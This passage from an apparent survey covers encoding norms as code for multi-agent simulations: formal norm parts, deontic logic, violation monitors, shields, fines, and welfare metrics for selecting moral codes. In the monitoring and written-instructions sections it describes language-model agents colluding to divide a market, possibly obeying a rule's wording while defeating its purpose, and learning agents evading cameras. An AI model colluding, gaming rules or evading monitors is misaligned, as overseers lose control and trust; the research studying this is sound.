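This can easily happen in the six-player game with the 0.75 multiplier, where contributing wastes tokens. Suppose the players have somehow come to punish anyone who does not contribute. A player who keeps all 10 tokens gains 8.75 but loses 9 when three punishers spend 1 token each, so everyone goes on contributing and stays poorer than they would be with no norm.

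## Writing norms as code, detecting violations and securing compliance

Norms that emerge from punishment, observation and talk exist only in the agents' learned behaviour. A researcher can see that a group punishes grey agents, but can't delete that norm, tighten it or copy it into another society. Hutchins's outer loop needs rules that a program can edit and that are exact enough for a program to detect violations. Hutchins compares such a code to a programming language's type system, which rejects certain operations whatever the programmer intends.

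### The parts of a formal norm

People can work with "do not steal" because they fill in the details themselves. A program needs every detail, as in this rule about loans:

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whom the norm binds | The borrower |
| Object | To whom the subject answers | The lender |
| Condition | When the norm applies | The lender has handed over food |
| Action | What the subject must, must not or may do | Must give back the same amount |
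| Deadline | By when | Within 10 steps |
| Consequence | What follows a breach | The borrower pays a fine to the lender |

*Noe* (2021), a paper on emotions and norms, uses the shorter form Norm(subject, object, antecedent, consequent). The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is what the subject must then bring about or avoid. If Alice commits to Bob to keep her distance during a pandemic, the norm is C(Alice, Bob, pandemic, distance), where C stands for commitment.

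Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, uses a version of this form for oceanographers who share instruments and data. It covers several types of norm, which differ in what counts as a breach:

| Type | A breach occurs when |
|---|---|
| Commitment | The condition holds and the subject has not done what it promised |
| Prohibition | The condition holds and the subject does the forbidden thing |
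| Authorisation | The condition does not hold and the subject acts anyway |
| Sanction | Never, even if the punishment does not follow |

A sanction usually applies when someone has broken another norm. For failing to punish to count as a violation too, a designer has to add a commitment to punish, which is a written metanorm.

Singh adds a fifth type, power, which is the ability to change other norms. A lender who cancels a debt uses a power, because canceling it ends the borrower's obligation. Agents can also have powers they are not supposed to use. In Singh's example, a system administrator creates an account without approval, and the account works even though creating it broke a rule. *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (2024) uses a language model and similar categories to turn written contracts into formal norms.

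Researchers often write norms in the notation of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q holds. Similarly, F(p | q) means that p is forbidden and P(p | q) that it is permitted. Since F(p | q) is equivalent to O(not p | q), a designer could write every prohibition as an obligation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan keep both because some norms are more natural to write one way than the other.

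Permissions are useful as exceptions to other norms, even though many systems, including the one in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), already let an agent do anything that no norm forbids. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a car that may not proceed at a red light but may turn right there if it is safe. Norms that give way to exceptions are called defeasible. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that defeasible norms allow a general duty to do something to coexist with a permission not to do it in a particular situation.

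### Three rules and a monitor

Here are three rules for a harvesting world in pseudocode. (In some recent simulations, language-model agents vote on laws written in a real programming language, Python.)

```
RULE no_taking
  binds      every agent X
  when       food F belongs to Y, and Y is not X
  forbids    X picks up F
  unless     Y has offered F to X
  on breach  X pays Y 10 points

RULE low_stock_cap
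  binds      every agent X
  when       patch P holds fewer than 5 pieces
  forbids    X harvests from P if X has already
             done so in the last 10 steps
  on breach  X pays 10 points

RULE repay
  binds      every agent X
  when       Y lends X n pieces of food
  requires   X gives Y n pieces
  deadline   10 steps after the loan
  on breach  X pays Y 10 points per missing piece
```

A monitor is a program that reads the record of actions and reports which agents broke which rules. The following log has three agents and one patch, which does not regrow during these steps:

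| Step | Food in patch | Event | Monitor's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | A lends B 2 pieces | New debt: B owes A 2 pieces by step 11 |
| 3 | 6 | C harvests 1 piece | No breach |
| 4 | 5 | B harvests 1 piece | No breach |
| 5 | 4 | C harvests 1 piece | C breaks the cap |
| 6 | 3 | A harvests 1 piece | No breach |
| 8 | 2 | B picks up a piece that belongs to C | B breaks the ban on taking |
| 9 | 2 | B gives A 1 piece | Debt falls to 1 piece |
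| 11 | 2 | Nothing happens | B breaks the duty to repay |

The monitor can detect the theft from step 8 alone if the world state includes who owns each piece and whether the owner has offered it. Detecting violations of the cap requires some history. At steps 5 and 6, C and A do the same thing to a patch that is running low, but only C breaks the rule, because C had harvested two steps earlier. The monitor must therefore store when each agent last harvested from each patch, which takes 60 numbers for 12 agents and five patches.

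An agent breaks the duty to repay by doing nothing, so the monitor has no suspicious action to detect. Instead, it keeps a list of open debts and checks it at every step.

A designer can also put the necessary history into the state. Ownership already works this way, since it summarises who picked or received what. If borrowers carried a visible token until they repaid, the current state would show every debt. The token would also help the learners, because an agent that sees only the present can't learn to meet a deadline it can't observe.

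*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* exactly defines norms with deadlines. Each norm has a condition, a deadline and a state that it forbids or requires. An agent breaks a prohibition if the forbidden state occurs once the condition has held and before the deadline passes. It breaks an obligation if the deadline arrives and the required state has not occurred since the condition held. The time needed to check a record grows linearly with its length, so monitoring takes little computation even in long simulations.

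### Words that a program cannot decide

"Do not harm" and "do not deceive" are obvious candidates for a moral code, but a log of actions has no entries for harm or deception. The designer has to add a constitutive norm, or counts-as rule, that ties the abstract word to something the program can detect. Mahmoud and colleagues relay an example in which one rule forbids vehicles in the park and another counts bicycles as vehicles. Neufeld's traffic example defines "unsafe" partly as moving within one metre of another object.

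A definition of harm can easily cover too much or too little. If harm includes lowering another agent's future reward, nearly every harvest from a shared patch is harmful. A definition limited to theft and beam hits would not cover an agent that blocks a doorway until its neighbour starves.

Deception is hard to detect because it depends on what the sender believed. If agent 4 reports that agent 7 emptied a patch, but the log shows that agent 2 did it, agent 4 may have lied or been mistaken. The monitor can compare the report with what agent 4 observed, which is probably the best available proxy for what it believed, but this misses true statements meant to mislead.

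Proxies also catch innocent agents. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 reports are lies, and that the check flags 80% of the lies and 6% of the honest reports. It then flags 40 lies and 57 honest reports, so honest agents receive most of the fines, and agents may learn to stop reporting altogether.

Neufeld's main experiment shows how much of a word's meaning can be lost when a norm is written as code. The agent plays a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, collecting food pellets and avoiding a ghost. When the agent eats a special pellet, the ghost turns blue and the agent can eat it for extra points. One norm requires the agent to be benevolent at all times. The counts-as rules state that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. They mention no other unkind act, so the duty of benevolence amounts to a ban on eating the ghost. Neufeld found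 that this duty led to the same behaviour as an earlier set of rules that imposed the ban directly.

Some outcomes are not under any one agent's control, so a rule can't forbid them directly. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* gives the example of traffic collisions. If the data show that collisions happen at high speed, a designer can forbid high speed instead, but the rule also slows down drivers who would not have crashed.

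### Breaches that nobody sees

In a simulation, the monitor can read the whole log, but the agents see only part of what happens. Hutchins wants other agents to be able to observe violations, and the three rules differ in how easily a bystander can do so. A bystander can see B take C's food, but has to remember C's first harvest to recognise the second as a breach. Only A and B know about the debt, unless one of them announces it. The designer can make all three kinds of breach visible by marking offenders, as in the experiment with the poisonous berries.

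Sometimes the monitor observes only some of the agents' actions. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) simulates robots that move between offices, with cameras in some of the corridors. No robot may enter an office that another robot occupies. Suppose a robot starts in office E, no camera records its first move, and a camera then films it leaving office A. The monitor can deduce that the robot entered A on its first move, and that it broke the rule if another robot was there at the time.

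With cameras in 40% of the corridors, an ordinary monitor detected 31% of the violations. A monitor that reconstructed unseen moves identified 40%. In a further 12%, it detected that a robot had broken the rule but could not determine which forbidden move the robot had made. Working out every possible combination of moves quickly requires too much computation, so these figures come from an approximate method, which handled simulations with hundreds of agents.

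The robots moved at random, however. Learning agents would discover where the cameras are and break the rule elsewhere, so a monitor would probably detect fewer of their violations.

### When rules conflict

At step 10 in the log, B still owes A one piece of food. Suppose B has no food left. It harvested at step 4 and the patch is low, so under the cap it can't harvest again before step 15. It may not take food from others, and the debt is due at step 11. Unless someone gives it food, B can't obey all three rules.

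A priority order determines which rule agents follow when two conflict. If the cap has priority over repayment, B misses the deadline and pays the fine. If repayment has priority, B may harvest, which leaves one piece in the patch, and a second debtor in the same position could destroy it. Because the order changes the outcome, a search over moral codes may have to include it. The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 6 for three rules to 3,628,800 for ten.

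Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents meet their obligations in the order they arose. This is simple, but it can make an agent finish a trivial task before an urgent one.

When conflicting rules are ranked by priority, breaking the lower-ranked rule has no consequences. Neufeld considers a driver who is forbidden to speed but ought to do so when taking a dying child to hospital. The logic treats this speeding as fully compliant, which seems right. The same treatment seems wrong if the agent caused the conflict itself, for example by borrowing food that it knew it could not replace. Neufeld would like to penalise agents in the second case but leaves open how a program could tell the two cases apart.

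Rules about what to do after a breach, called contrary-to-duty obligations, cause more serious problems. "Do not take food, but if you do, give it back" contains one. Suppose an agent ought to do *a*, and if it doesn't, it ought to do *b* rather than *c*. In Neufeld's system, the duty to do *a* makes *b* and *c* equally forbidden. The agent gets the same penalty for both, so it has no incentive to choose the better one. Neufeld suggests larger penalties for actions that violate more of the code.

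Sanctions also apply only after a breach. As with metanorms, enforcing a duty to punish requires punishing agents that neglect it, which creates another duty to punish, and so on without end. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) ends this chain by letting a norm about punishment also apply to agents that break that same norm.

Even a complete code will sometimes produce a verdict that nobody wants. Singh describes a researcher who breaks an agreement to warn the press about a dangerous algal bloom, and the organisation excuses the breach. A program can make that exception only if somebody anticipated it. But adding an exception for every such case would conflict with Hutchins's view that a good code is as simple as possible, because every rule restricts agents and takes resources to enforce.

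### Computing norms from recorded behaviour

A designer could try to compute norms from data instead of writing them by hand. Each record of past behaviour gets a label, such as "good" if the patches survived and "bad" if they did not. The program then searches for a norm that agents break in every bad record and in no good one. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* proves that this problem is NP-complete for both prohibitions and obligations, and that finding the smallest change to an existing prohibition that makes it fit the records is also NP-complete.

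The number of candidate prohibitions grows exponentially with the number of different states in the records. The condition, the forbidden state and the deadline each correspond to a set of states. With 10 states, there are 2¹⁰ possible sets for each part, and so 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible prohibitions. With 20 states, there are about 10¹⁸.

A clever program need not try them all, but the proof shows that a method that always found the norm quickly would also solve a notoriously hard puzzle called 3SAT. In this puzzle, every variable is either true or false, and each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. The proof turns any such puzzle into a set of records:

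1. In the simplest bad record, state *s* leads straight to state *t*. Together with some of the good records, this forces *s* to be the norm's condition and *t* to be the forbidden state.
2. Each variable has one state for "true" and one for "false". In a good record, both occur between *s* and *t*, so at least one of them must be a deadline, which ends the prohibition before *t*. In a bad record, each occurs alone between an *s* and a *t*, so at least one of them must not be a deadline. Exactly one is therefore a deadline, and this gives the variable its value.
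3. For each clause, a good record passes from *s* to *t* through the states for its three conditions. At least one of these must be a deadline, which means that at least one of the three conditions holds.

Finding the norm is then the same as solving the puzzle. Checking a proposed norm against the records is still easy, so an evolutionary search can test many candidates.

Some sets of records have no solution. If the sequence $s_1, s_2, s_3$ is good and $s_1, s_1, s_2, s_3$ is bad, no norm of this form can separate them, because these norms can't depend on how often a state occurs. For the same reason, they can't express the cap on harvesting unless the state includes each agent's recent harvests.

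Learning agents will change their behaviour once a new rule applies, so a norm that fits every record of their behaviour under the old rules may still fail. The designer therefore has to test it on new learners.

### Removing and filtering forbidden actions

A designer can make violations impossible or leave them possible and attach consequences, which *Governing Governance* (2017) calls regimentation and enforcement. In practice, the designer of a simulation can choose among four methods, which provide different information about the agents' incentives:

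| Method | What happens when an agent would break a rule | What the results reveal about incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Removing actions | The action is not available | Nothing |
| Supervising reasoner | A program blocks the action | What the agent would have done, if the program records it |
| Fines | The agent can go ahead but may lose reward | How large a fine it takes to stop the agent |
| Written instructions | The agent can go ahead without penalty | Whether the agent obeys when it has no material reason to |

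In the public goods game, a designer could remove every option except contributing all 10 tokens. The six players would then earn 15 tokens each and never break the rule, but the designer could not tell which of them would defect if given the chance. Removing actions is still a useful first test, because a rule that does not help the group even when nobody can break it is not worth enforcing.

A milder version makes forbidden actions less likely. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, place a program called a shield between an agent and the world. The shield multiplies the probability of each action by the chance that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

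$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

"Safe" can mean compliance with any norm. Suppose an agent would steal with probability 0.6 and wait with probability 0.4, and the shield rates stealing as 10% safe and waiting as 100% safe. The probability of stealing falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or about 0.13. The agent still steals occasionally, so it can learn from the consequences. If the shield rated stealing as 0% safe, the agent would never steal. Chatterji and Acar also report that giving shields to only some of the agents can make the whole group considerably safer.

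A supervising reasoner is more flexible because it works out at every step which actions the norms allow. Neufeld's supervisor does this as follows:

1. It translates the current state into a list of facts.
2. It gives the facts, the norms and their priorities to a theorem prover, a program that derives logical conclusions.
3. It removes the actions that break a norm, and the agent chooses the best of the rest.
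4. If every action breaks some norm, it scores the actions by how much of the code they violate and recommends the least bad ones.

Neufeld tested the supervisor on Pac-Man agents and compared it with penalties during training. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games, and the supervisor blocked actions only in the test games:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
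|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary learner with supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Learner with penalties | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Learner with penalties and supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor stopped the ordinary learner from eating ghosts, but the learner's score then fell from 442 to 25 because its policy relied on eating them. The drop gives a rough idea of how much the agent depended on breaking the rule. An experimenter who only ran the agent with the supervisor would not notice this dependence. Neufeld compares the learner with a car that discovers a road is private only when it gets there and has to turn back. A car that had learned the rule earlier would have taken another route.

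The agents with penalties learned from two numbers, their game score and their violations. One version put avoiding violations first and used the score only to choose among equally compliant actions. Another added the two numbers, with a suitable weight on violations, and learned the same policy. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as fully ethical, since doubling every penalty does not change how the policies rank. But an agent that puts compliance first will not break the rule for any gain, so its behavior can't be used to measure how strong the temptation is.

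### Fines and the deterrence condition

For a selfish learner with a single reward, a fine is simply a cost, and its size matters. Let $g$ be the gain from breaking a rule, $q$ the probability that the monitor detects the breach, and $f$ the fine. A breach brings $g - qf$ on average, compared with 0 for complying, so the agent does better to comply if

$$qf > g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f > \frac{g}{q}.$$

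In the public goods game, a player gains 7.5 tokens by keeping all 10. If the monitor detects half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 7.5 / 0.5 = 15 tokens to deter this. With a fine of exactly 15, the player has no reason to prefer either choice.

Better monitoring allows smaller fines. At the 31% detection rate of Criado and Such's ordinary monitor, the fine would have to exceed 24.2 tokens. If reconstructing unseen actions raised the rate to 52%, a fine just above 14.4 tokens would be enough.

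Large fines can be impossible to collect. A player who free-rides on five contributors ends the round with 22.5 tokens. If the monitor detects a third of breaches or fewer, even a fine of all 22.5 tokens is too small to deter free-riding.

Wrongful fines also weaken deterrence, because an agent that may have to pay anyway has less reason to comply. If the monitor fines an innocent agent with probability $e$, the condition becomes

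$$(q - e)f > g.$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $e = 0.1$, the fine has to exceed 18.75 tokens. A poor proxy for deception can therefore make lying more attractive even if it catches many liars.

Delaying a fine has a similar effect. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives a fine that comes ten steps later 35% of the weight of an immediate one, so the fine would have to exceed 43 tokens instead of 15. The agent also has to learn which action caused the fine, which is the same problem as with the slow-acting poison.

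Fines seem the most useful of the four methods for Hutchins's purpose, because the experimenter can vary them and see when behaviour changes. Purely selfish players who face a 50% detection rate should start contributing once the fine exceeds 15 tokens. If players already contribute at 5, they may have another motive, or they may not have learned how often they could escape detection. If they still free-ride at 30, they may have found a way to avoid detection. A single very large fine would reveal none of this, because almost everyone would comply.

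### Written instructions

Language-model agents can read rules, so the easiest way to seek compliance is to include the rule in their instructions. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether this is enough. In their simulation, two agents run competing firms that make the same two products, and each round they decide how much of each to produce. They can collude by dividing the market so that each firm dominates one product.

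The researchers compared three setups, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their instructions included a constitution that forbade collusion. In the third, a program checked for evidence of collusion and gave offenders a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Offenders had ways to return to good standing. The design follows the same deterrence condition, where the gain is the extra profit from collusion.

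On a scale from 0 to 4, collusion averaged 3.1 without rules and 1.8 with enforcement. The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. The constitution alone did not reliably reduce collusion.

These results are strong evidence against relying on a written ban when breaking it is profitable, but they don't isolate the effect of the fines. Agents in the enforcement condition also received a notice every round about their status and possible penalties, so they had different information as well as different incentives.

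The collusion score is also a proxy. The rule requires each firm to choose its quantities independently, but a program can't verify this from market data. The enforcement program therefore checks for signs that the firms have divided the market. The collusion score measures similar signs: how much each firm specialises and how much one firm dominates each product. Two firms that cut their output equally in both markets could raise prices and still score 0, so some of the improvement might come from firms that followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose.

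Written instructions show what a model does with a rule when nothing enforces it. A model may obey because of its training, because of how it interprets the situation or because it loses little by obeying. Raising the profit from breaking the rule would help to distinguish these explanations. Enforcing the same rule without telling the agents at first would also help. If their behaviour changes only after the first fines, they are responding to the incentive rather than the text.

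## Choosing the group outcome to optimise

A monitor can enforce foolish rules as well as sensible ones, and *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) points out that norms may fail to promote the values they are meant to serve. The outer loop therefore selects codes by group fitness $F(c)$, not by compliance. The experimenter makes the main moral decision before the search begins, when writing the formula for $F(c)$. If the formula scores only output, the search will keep a code that raises output even if half the agents starve.

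### The usual measures and how they fail

No single number can adequately track a society like the one in Commons Harvest, according to Perolat and colleagues, who proposed four measures that researchers still use. Suppose that $n$ agents play for $T$ steps and agent $i$ collects a total reward of $R_i$. Three of the four measures, together with the minimum, rest on these formulas:

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i R_i, \qquad M = \min_i R_i, \qquad G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2n \sum_i R_i}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i.$$

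$U$ is the total reward per step, and $M$ is the worst-off agent's reward. $G$ is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents receive the same reward and approaches 1 when one agent in a large group receives all of it. Researchers usually report equality, $1 - G$. Sustainability, $S$, depends on $t_i$, the average step at which agent $i$ receives a reward, so it falls if the food runs out early. Peace is the average number of agents in play, excluding those temporarily removed after being hit. Other researchers count attacks instead.

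These measures can rank the same two societies in opposite orders. Suppose that six agents end up with the following payoffs under codes A and B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 25, 25, 10, 5, 5, 5 |
| Total | 60 | 75 |
| Minimum | 10 | 5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.37 |
| Product of payoffs | 1,000,000 | 781,250 |

A search that maximises the total payoff keeps B, and one that maximises the minimum keeps A. A compromise could score each outcome as $1 - w$ times the average payoff plus $w$ times the minimum. A then scores 10 and B scores $12.5 - 7.5w$, so the search keeps A if $w$ exceeds one third. The value of $w$, which looks like a technical setting, therefore determines whether three agents lose half their income so that two others can more than double theirs.

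Optimising the Gini coefficient alone is risky. In the public goods game, six free-riders keep 10 tokens each and have a Gini coefficient of 0. If five players contribute and one does not, each contributor ends with 12.5 tokens and the free-rider with 22.5, and the coefficient is 0.10. Everyone is richer in the second group, but minimising the coefficient would select the first. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same flaw in several other indices of inequality. One remedy is to multiply equality by a measure of output, as *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) does with the return on investment. If equality is one minus the Gini coefficient and output is total tokens, the group with one free-rider scores 77 and the six free-riders score 60.

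The equality measure also stops making sense when rewards can be negative, because its formula divides by the total reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) reports equality values as low as −15.9 in Cleanup, where cleaning and fines subtract points.

Sustainability, by contrast, ignores how much the agents collect. In Gallego's version of Gathering, a simple Q-learner scored 508 on this measure, slightly above the 503 of the best program, although it gathered only a sixth as much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) instead reports how long the shared resource survives and the share of actions that take more than it can replace. A high total can also hide violence. In Commons Harvest, a search that optimised only the harvest would have kept the shooting.

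The experimenter must also decide which rewards to count. If an agent gets 5 points for being kind, those points do not mean it has obtained any food. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) computes all four measures from the environment's original rewards, not the altered ones. This seems the right practice for agents with moral rewards too.

### Comparing one agent's points with another's

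The scale of an agent's rewards is largely a matter of convenience in reinforcement learning. Multiplying them all by 4 doesn't change which policy is best for the agent, but it can change which code the search selects. If the three poorest agents in the example received 4 points for each point they now earn, the total would be 150 under code A and 120 under code B. A search that maximises the total would switch from B to A only because the scale had changed. The product of payoffs would still be higher under A, because the new scale multiplies both products by 64.

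Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, argue that the choice of formula should depend on which comparisons between agents the designer can defend:

| What the designer can compare across agents | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Minimum |
| The size of gains and losses | Total, possibly weighted |
| Gains, losses and absolute levels | Average, adjusted for inequality |
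| Nothing | Product of each agent's gain over a benchmark |

These results follow from a few axioms, for example that an outcome better for everyone must rank higher. Using the minimum also requires an assumption about equity, and using the product requires a fixed benchmark that is worse for every agent.

Hutchins's three agents have different goals (paperclips, profit and biodiversity), and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. The product of their gains seems the best fit there, with each agent's gain measured against what it achieves when there is no code. The experimenter would have to discard any code that leaves an agent worse off than having no code, since two negative gains multiply to a positive number.

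The choice does not always matter. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on two-player games, found that the total, minimum and product of the players' payoffs largely agreed, and reports mainly the total. An exception was Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way. Mutual cooperation often has the same total as an outcome in which only one player concedes, but a higher minimum and product. Larger groups can divide their gains in many more ways, so the three scores probably disagree more often.

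### The Stability Score

Kumar, Saito and colleagues combine three measures into one number in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. Six language-model agents in two teams gather materials for two building projects, and every 10 turns a program called the Overseer eliminates whichever agent has contributed least. After 40 turns, the society's Stability Score is

$$\max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C).$$

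$P$ is the average completion of the two projects, $V$ is the share of agents still alive, and $C$ is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1.

Under these weights, a theft lowers the score by 0.02, as much as losing 4 percentage points of construction. Killing an agent lowers it by 0.07, because it also removes a survivor, so a killing raises the score overall if it adds more than 14 percentage points of construction. After the tenth attack or theft, further thefts don't lower the score.

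The Overseer eliminates four of the six agents whatever they do. $V$ therefore cannot exceed one third, and the highest possible score is 0.6. The published breakdown shows what each part contributed:

| Code | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.131 | 0.000 | −0.200 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written (helpful, harmless, honest) | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.249 |
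| Written by Claude in one attempt | 0.254 | 0.100 | −0.018 | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 0.456 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.556 |

Among codes without violence, the Stability Score measures only construction. The evolved code scores 0.307 higher than the hand-written one, entirely because of productivity. Survival adds 0.1 to each of the three non-adversarial codes, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Survival falls only when agents kill each other, which the conflict term already penalises.

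The survival term does not reflect Rawls's concern for the worst-off, although Kumar and colleagues say it does, identifying the worst-off as the agents that the Overseer eliminates. Under every peaceful code, the Overseer removes one agent at turn 10, another at turn 20, and so on, so no such code can improve the position of those agents. $V$ is also an average over the group, whereas Rawls's principle concerns the lowest position. One of the evolved rules requires each agent to keep its deposits above those of its lowest teammate, which helps that agent only by leaving another with the lowest deposits. A score closer to Rawls's principle would measure how the least fortunate agent fared, and would need a world in which the number of deaths depends on the rules.

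The productivity term doesn't measure welfare either, since no agent lives in the shelter or eats from the market. $P$ is computed from total deposits, regardless of who made them, even though Kumar and colleagues object to scoring total deposits because one agent might do all the work while the others free-ride. Their definition of success requires a survivor from each team, but the score omits this condition, so two survivors from the same team earn the full 0.1.

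As a check, they varied the weights, and in all 27 combinations the evolved code ranked first, the hand-written code second and the adversarial code third. Any positive weights would have given this ranking, because the evolved code scores higher than the hand-written one on productivity and the same on the other two measures, and the hand-written code scores higher than the adversarial one on all three.

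The floor at zero can hide differences between bad codes. Without it, the adversarial code would score −0.069 and a slightly less violent version might score −0.03. The floor raises both to 0, so the search can't use the scores to favour the better code. The published search program sensibly omits the floor.

### Who counts, and over what period

If the three poorest agents under code B died, the average payoff among living agents would rise from 12.5 to 20 and the minimum from 5 to 10. A score that covers only survivors can therefore favour a code under which poor agents die. The simplest fix is to keep dead agents in the calculation, with a payoff of zero from the time they die.

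A total gives every agent the same weight unless the designer decides otherwise. Hall and colleagues note that weights can reflect entitlements, priority or the number of people an agent represents. Anyone outside the formula has a weight of zero, which matters when a code could help its own group by harming outsiders. It also matters for beings that are not agents, such as the animals in Hutchins's example, which have no payoff even though one agent wants biodiversity.

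A similar question is how to weigh rewards over time. Suppose one code yields 2 points a step for 300 steps and then the food runs out, while another yields 1 point a step for all 1,000 steps. The second earns more in total, 1,000 against 600. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the first is worth more, about 190 against 100. Agents usually learn from discounted rewards, but the experimenter need not score the society that way. A fixed end to the episode also causes a problem, because agents can strip the last patch on the final step without lowering the score. Adding the value of the remaining food to the score would correct this.

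When the score is a total, it makes no difference whether the experimenter adds up over agents, time steps or runs first. For the minimum, the order matters. Hall and colleagues illustrate this with two agents and a task that comes up twice. Each time, either one agent does it at a cost of 10, or they split it at a cost of 8 each. The table gives the cost to the worst-off agent, so lower is better:

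| Method of scoring | Always split | Take turns | Toss a coin each time | Toss once, then take turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected costs, each round separately | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual costs, each round separately | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected costs, both rounds together | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual costs, both rounds together | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Scoring each round separately does not reward compensating an agent for a burden it bore in an earlier round. If the score uses expected burdens instead, tossing a fair coin to decide who bears each burden counts as fair, even when the same agent loses twice.

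To judge a moral code meant to protect the worst-off, an experimenter should find the lowest payoff in each run and then average those minimums across runs. Averaging each agent's payoff across runs first can hide severe harm. Suppose one of six agents, chosen at random in each run, starves with a payoff of 0 while the others get 12. Over many runs, each agent's average approaches 10, so the lowest average does too, but the average of the lowest payoffs is 0.

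### Differences due to chance

Kumar and colleagues ran each candidate code twice during the search. The hand-written code's score had a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, so the average of two runs has a standard error of about 0.035. If 30 equally good codes varied this much, the search would select the one with the luckiest runs, and its score would on average be about 0.07 too high.

The evolved code scored 0.577 in the search and averaged 0.556 over ten runs. Selection on noisy scores tends to produce this kind of drop, although here it is small compared with the code's lead over the others. (The ten runs supposedly include the two from the search, but the highest score reported among them is 0.570.) Rerunning the finalists on fresh random seeds and using only the new runs to estimate their scores guards against inflated scores and takes little compute. Giving rival codes the same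 starting maps also helps, because differences between maps then largely cancel out.

### Measuring how well a norm serves a value

A designer may want to know whether a norm promotes a specific value, such as safety, but earlier methods often took the answer as an input. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) assigns each norm a number for its support of the society's values and selects the set of norms with the best weighted sum of value support, cost and coverage. The calculation does not check whether the assigned numbers are correct.

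Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, build on the idea that a value ranks states of the world, and compute a norm's support from the states it leads to. For a norm $n$ and a value $v$, their degree of alignment is

$$D_{n,v} = \frac{1}{|\Pi_n|}\sum_{p \in \Pi_n} \frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|} \Delta_v(s_{d-1}, s_d).$$

The set $\Pi_n$ contains the paths the world can follow under the norm, and $\Delta_v$, which lies between −1 and 1, is how much better or worse each step makes things according to the value. The formula averages the changes along each path, then averages the results across paths. In the paper's example, a norm of always driving slowly keeps the car safe, so nothing changes and the norm scores 0 for safety. A norm that allows fast driving when the car is safe can lead to an unsafe state (−0.2) and then an accident (−0.4). It scores about −0.22 on average over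 the possible paths. Subtracting one score from the other shows which norm serves safety better.

The formula measures change, so a world that stays in ruins also scores 0. If $\Delta_v$ is the difference in safety between two states, the changes along a path add up to the final safety minus the initial safety, and a society that recovers from a famine scores the same as one that never had a famine. Barez and Torr also treat all paths as equally likely, and acknowledge that listing them is infeasible in a large world. In a simulation, averaging the level of the value over the paths that trained agents take would be better.

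Norms often work only in combination, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each norm adds over every order in which the norms could be added. In the public goods game, a rule to contribute everything and a fine for breaking it have no effect on selfish players unless both are in place. Together they add 30 tokens, so each gets credit for 15, although removing either would lose all 30.

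These methods still need someone to state the values. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn them. Agents compare pairs of recorded behaviours, stating which better serves each named value and which they prefer overall. From the answers, the program learns one reward function per value, which the whole society shares, and sorts the agents into groups that weigh the values differently. It assumes that an agent prefers behaviour $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability

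$$\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)} + e^{R(\tau')}},$$

where $R$ is the total reward under the agent's weights. In a firefighting task with 15 simulated agents, the learned groups matched 97% of the agents' overall preferences on new comparisons. In a driving task with 28 agents the figure was 91%, but the program matched only 75% of the judgements about comfort.

The test favoured the method because the simulated agents shared one meaning for each value and combined values by fixed weights, as the method assumes. People may not do either of these things. Even a perfect result would give the experimenter a separate score for each group, but not a way to combine them.

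### One score or several

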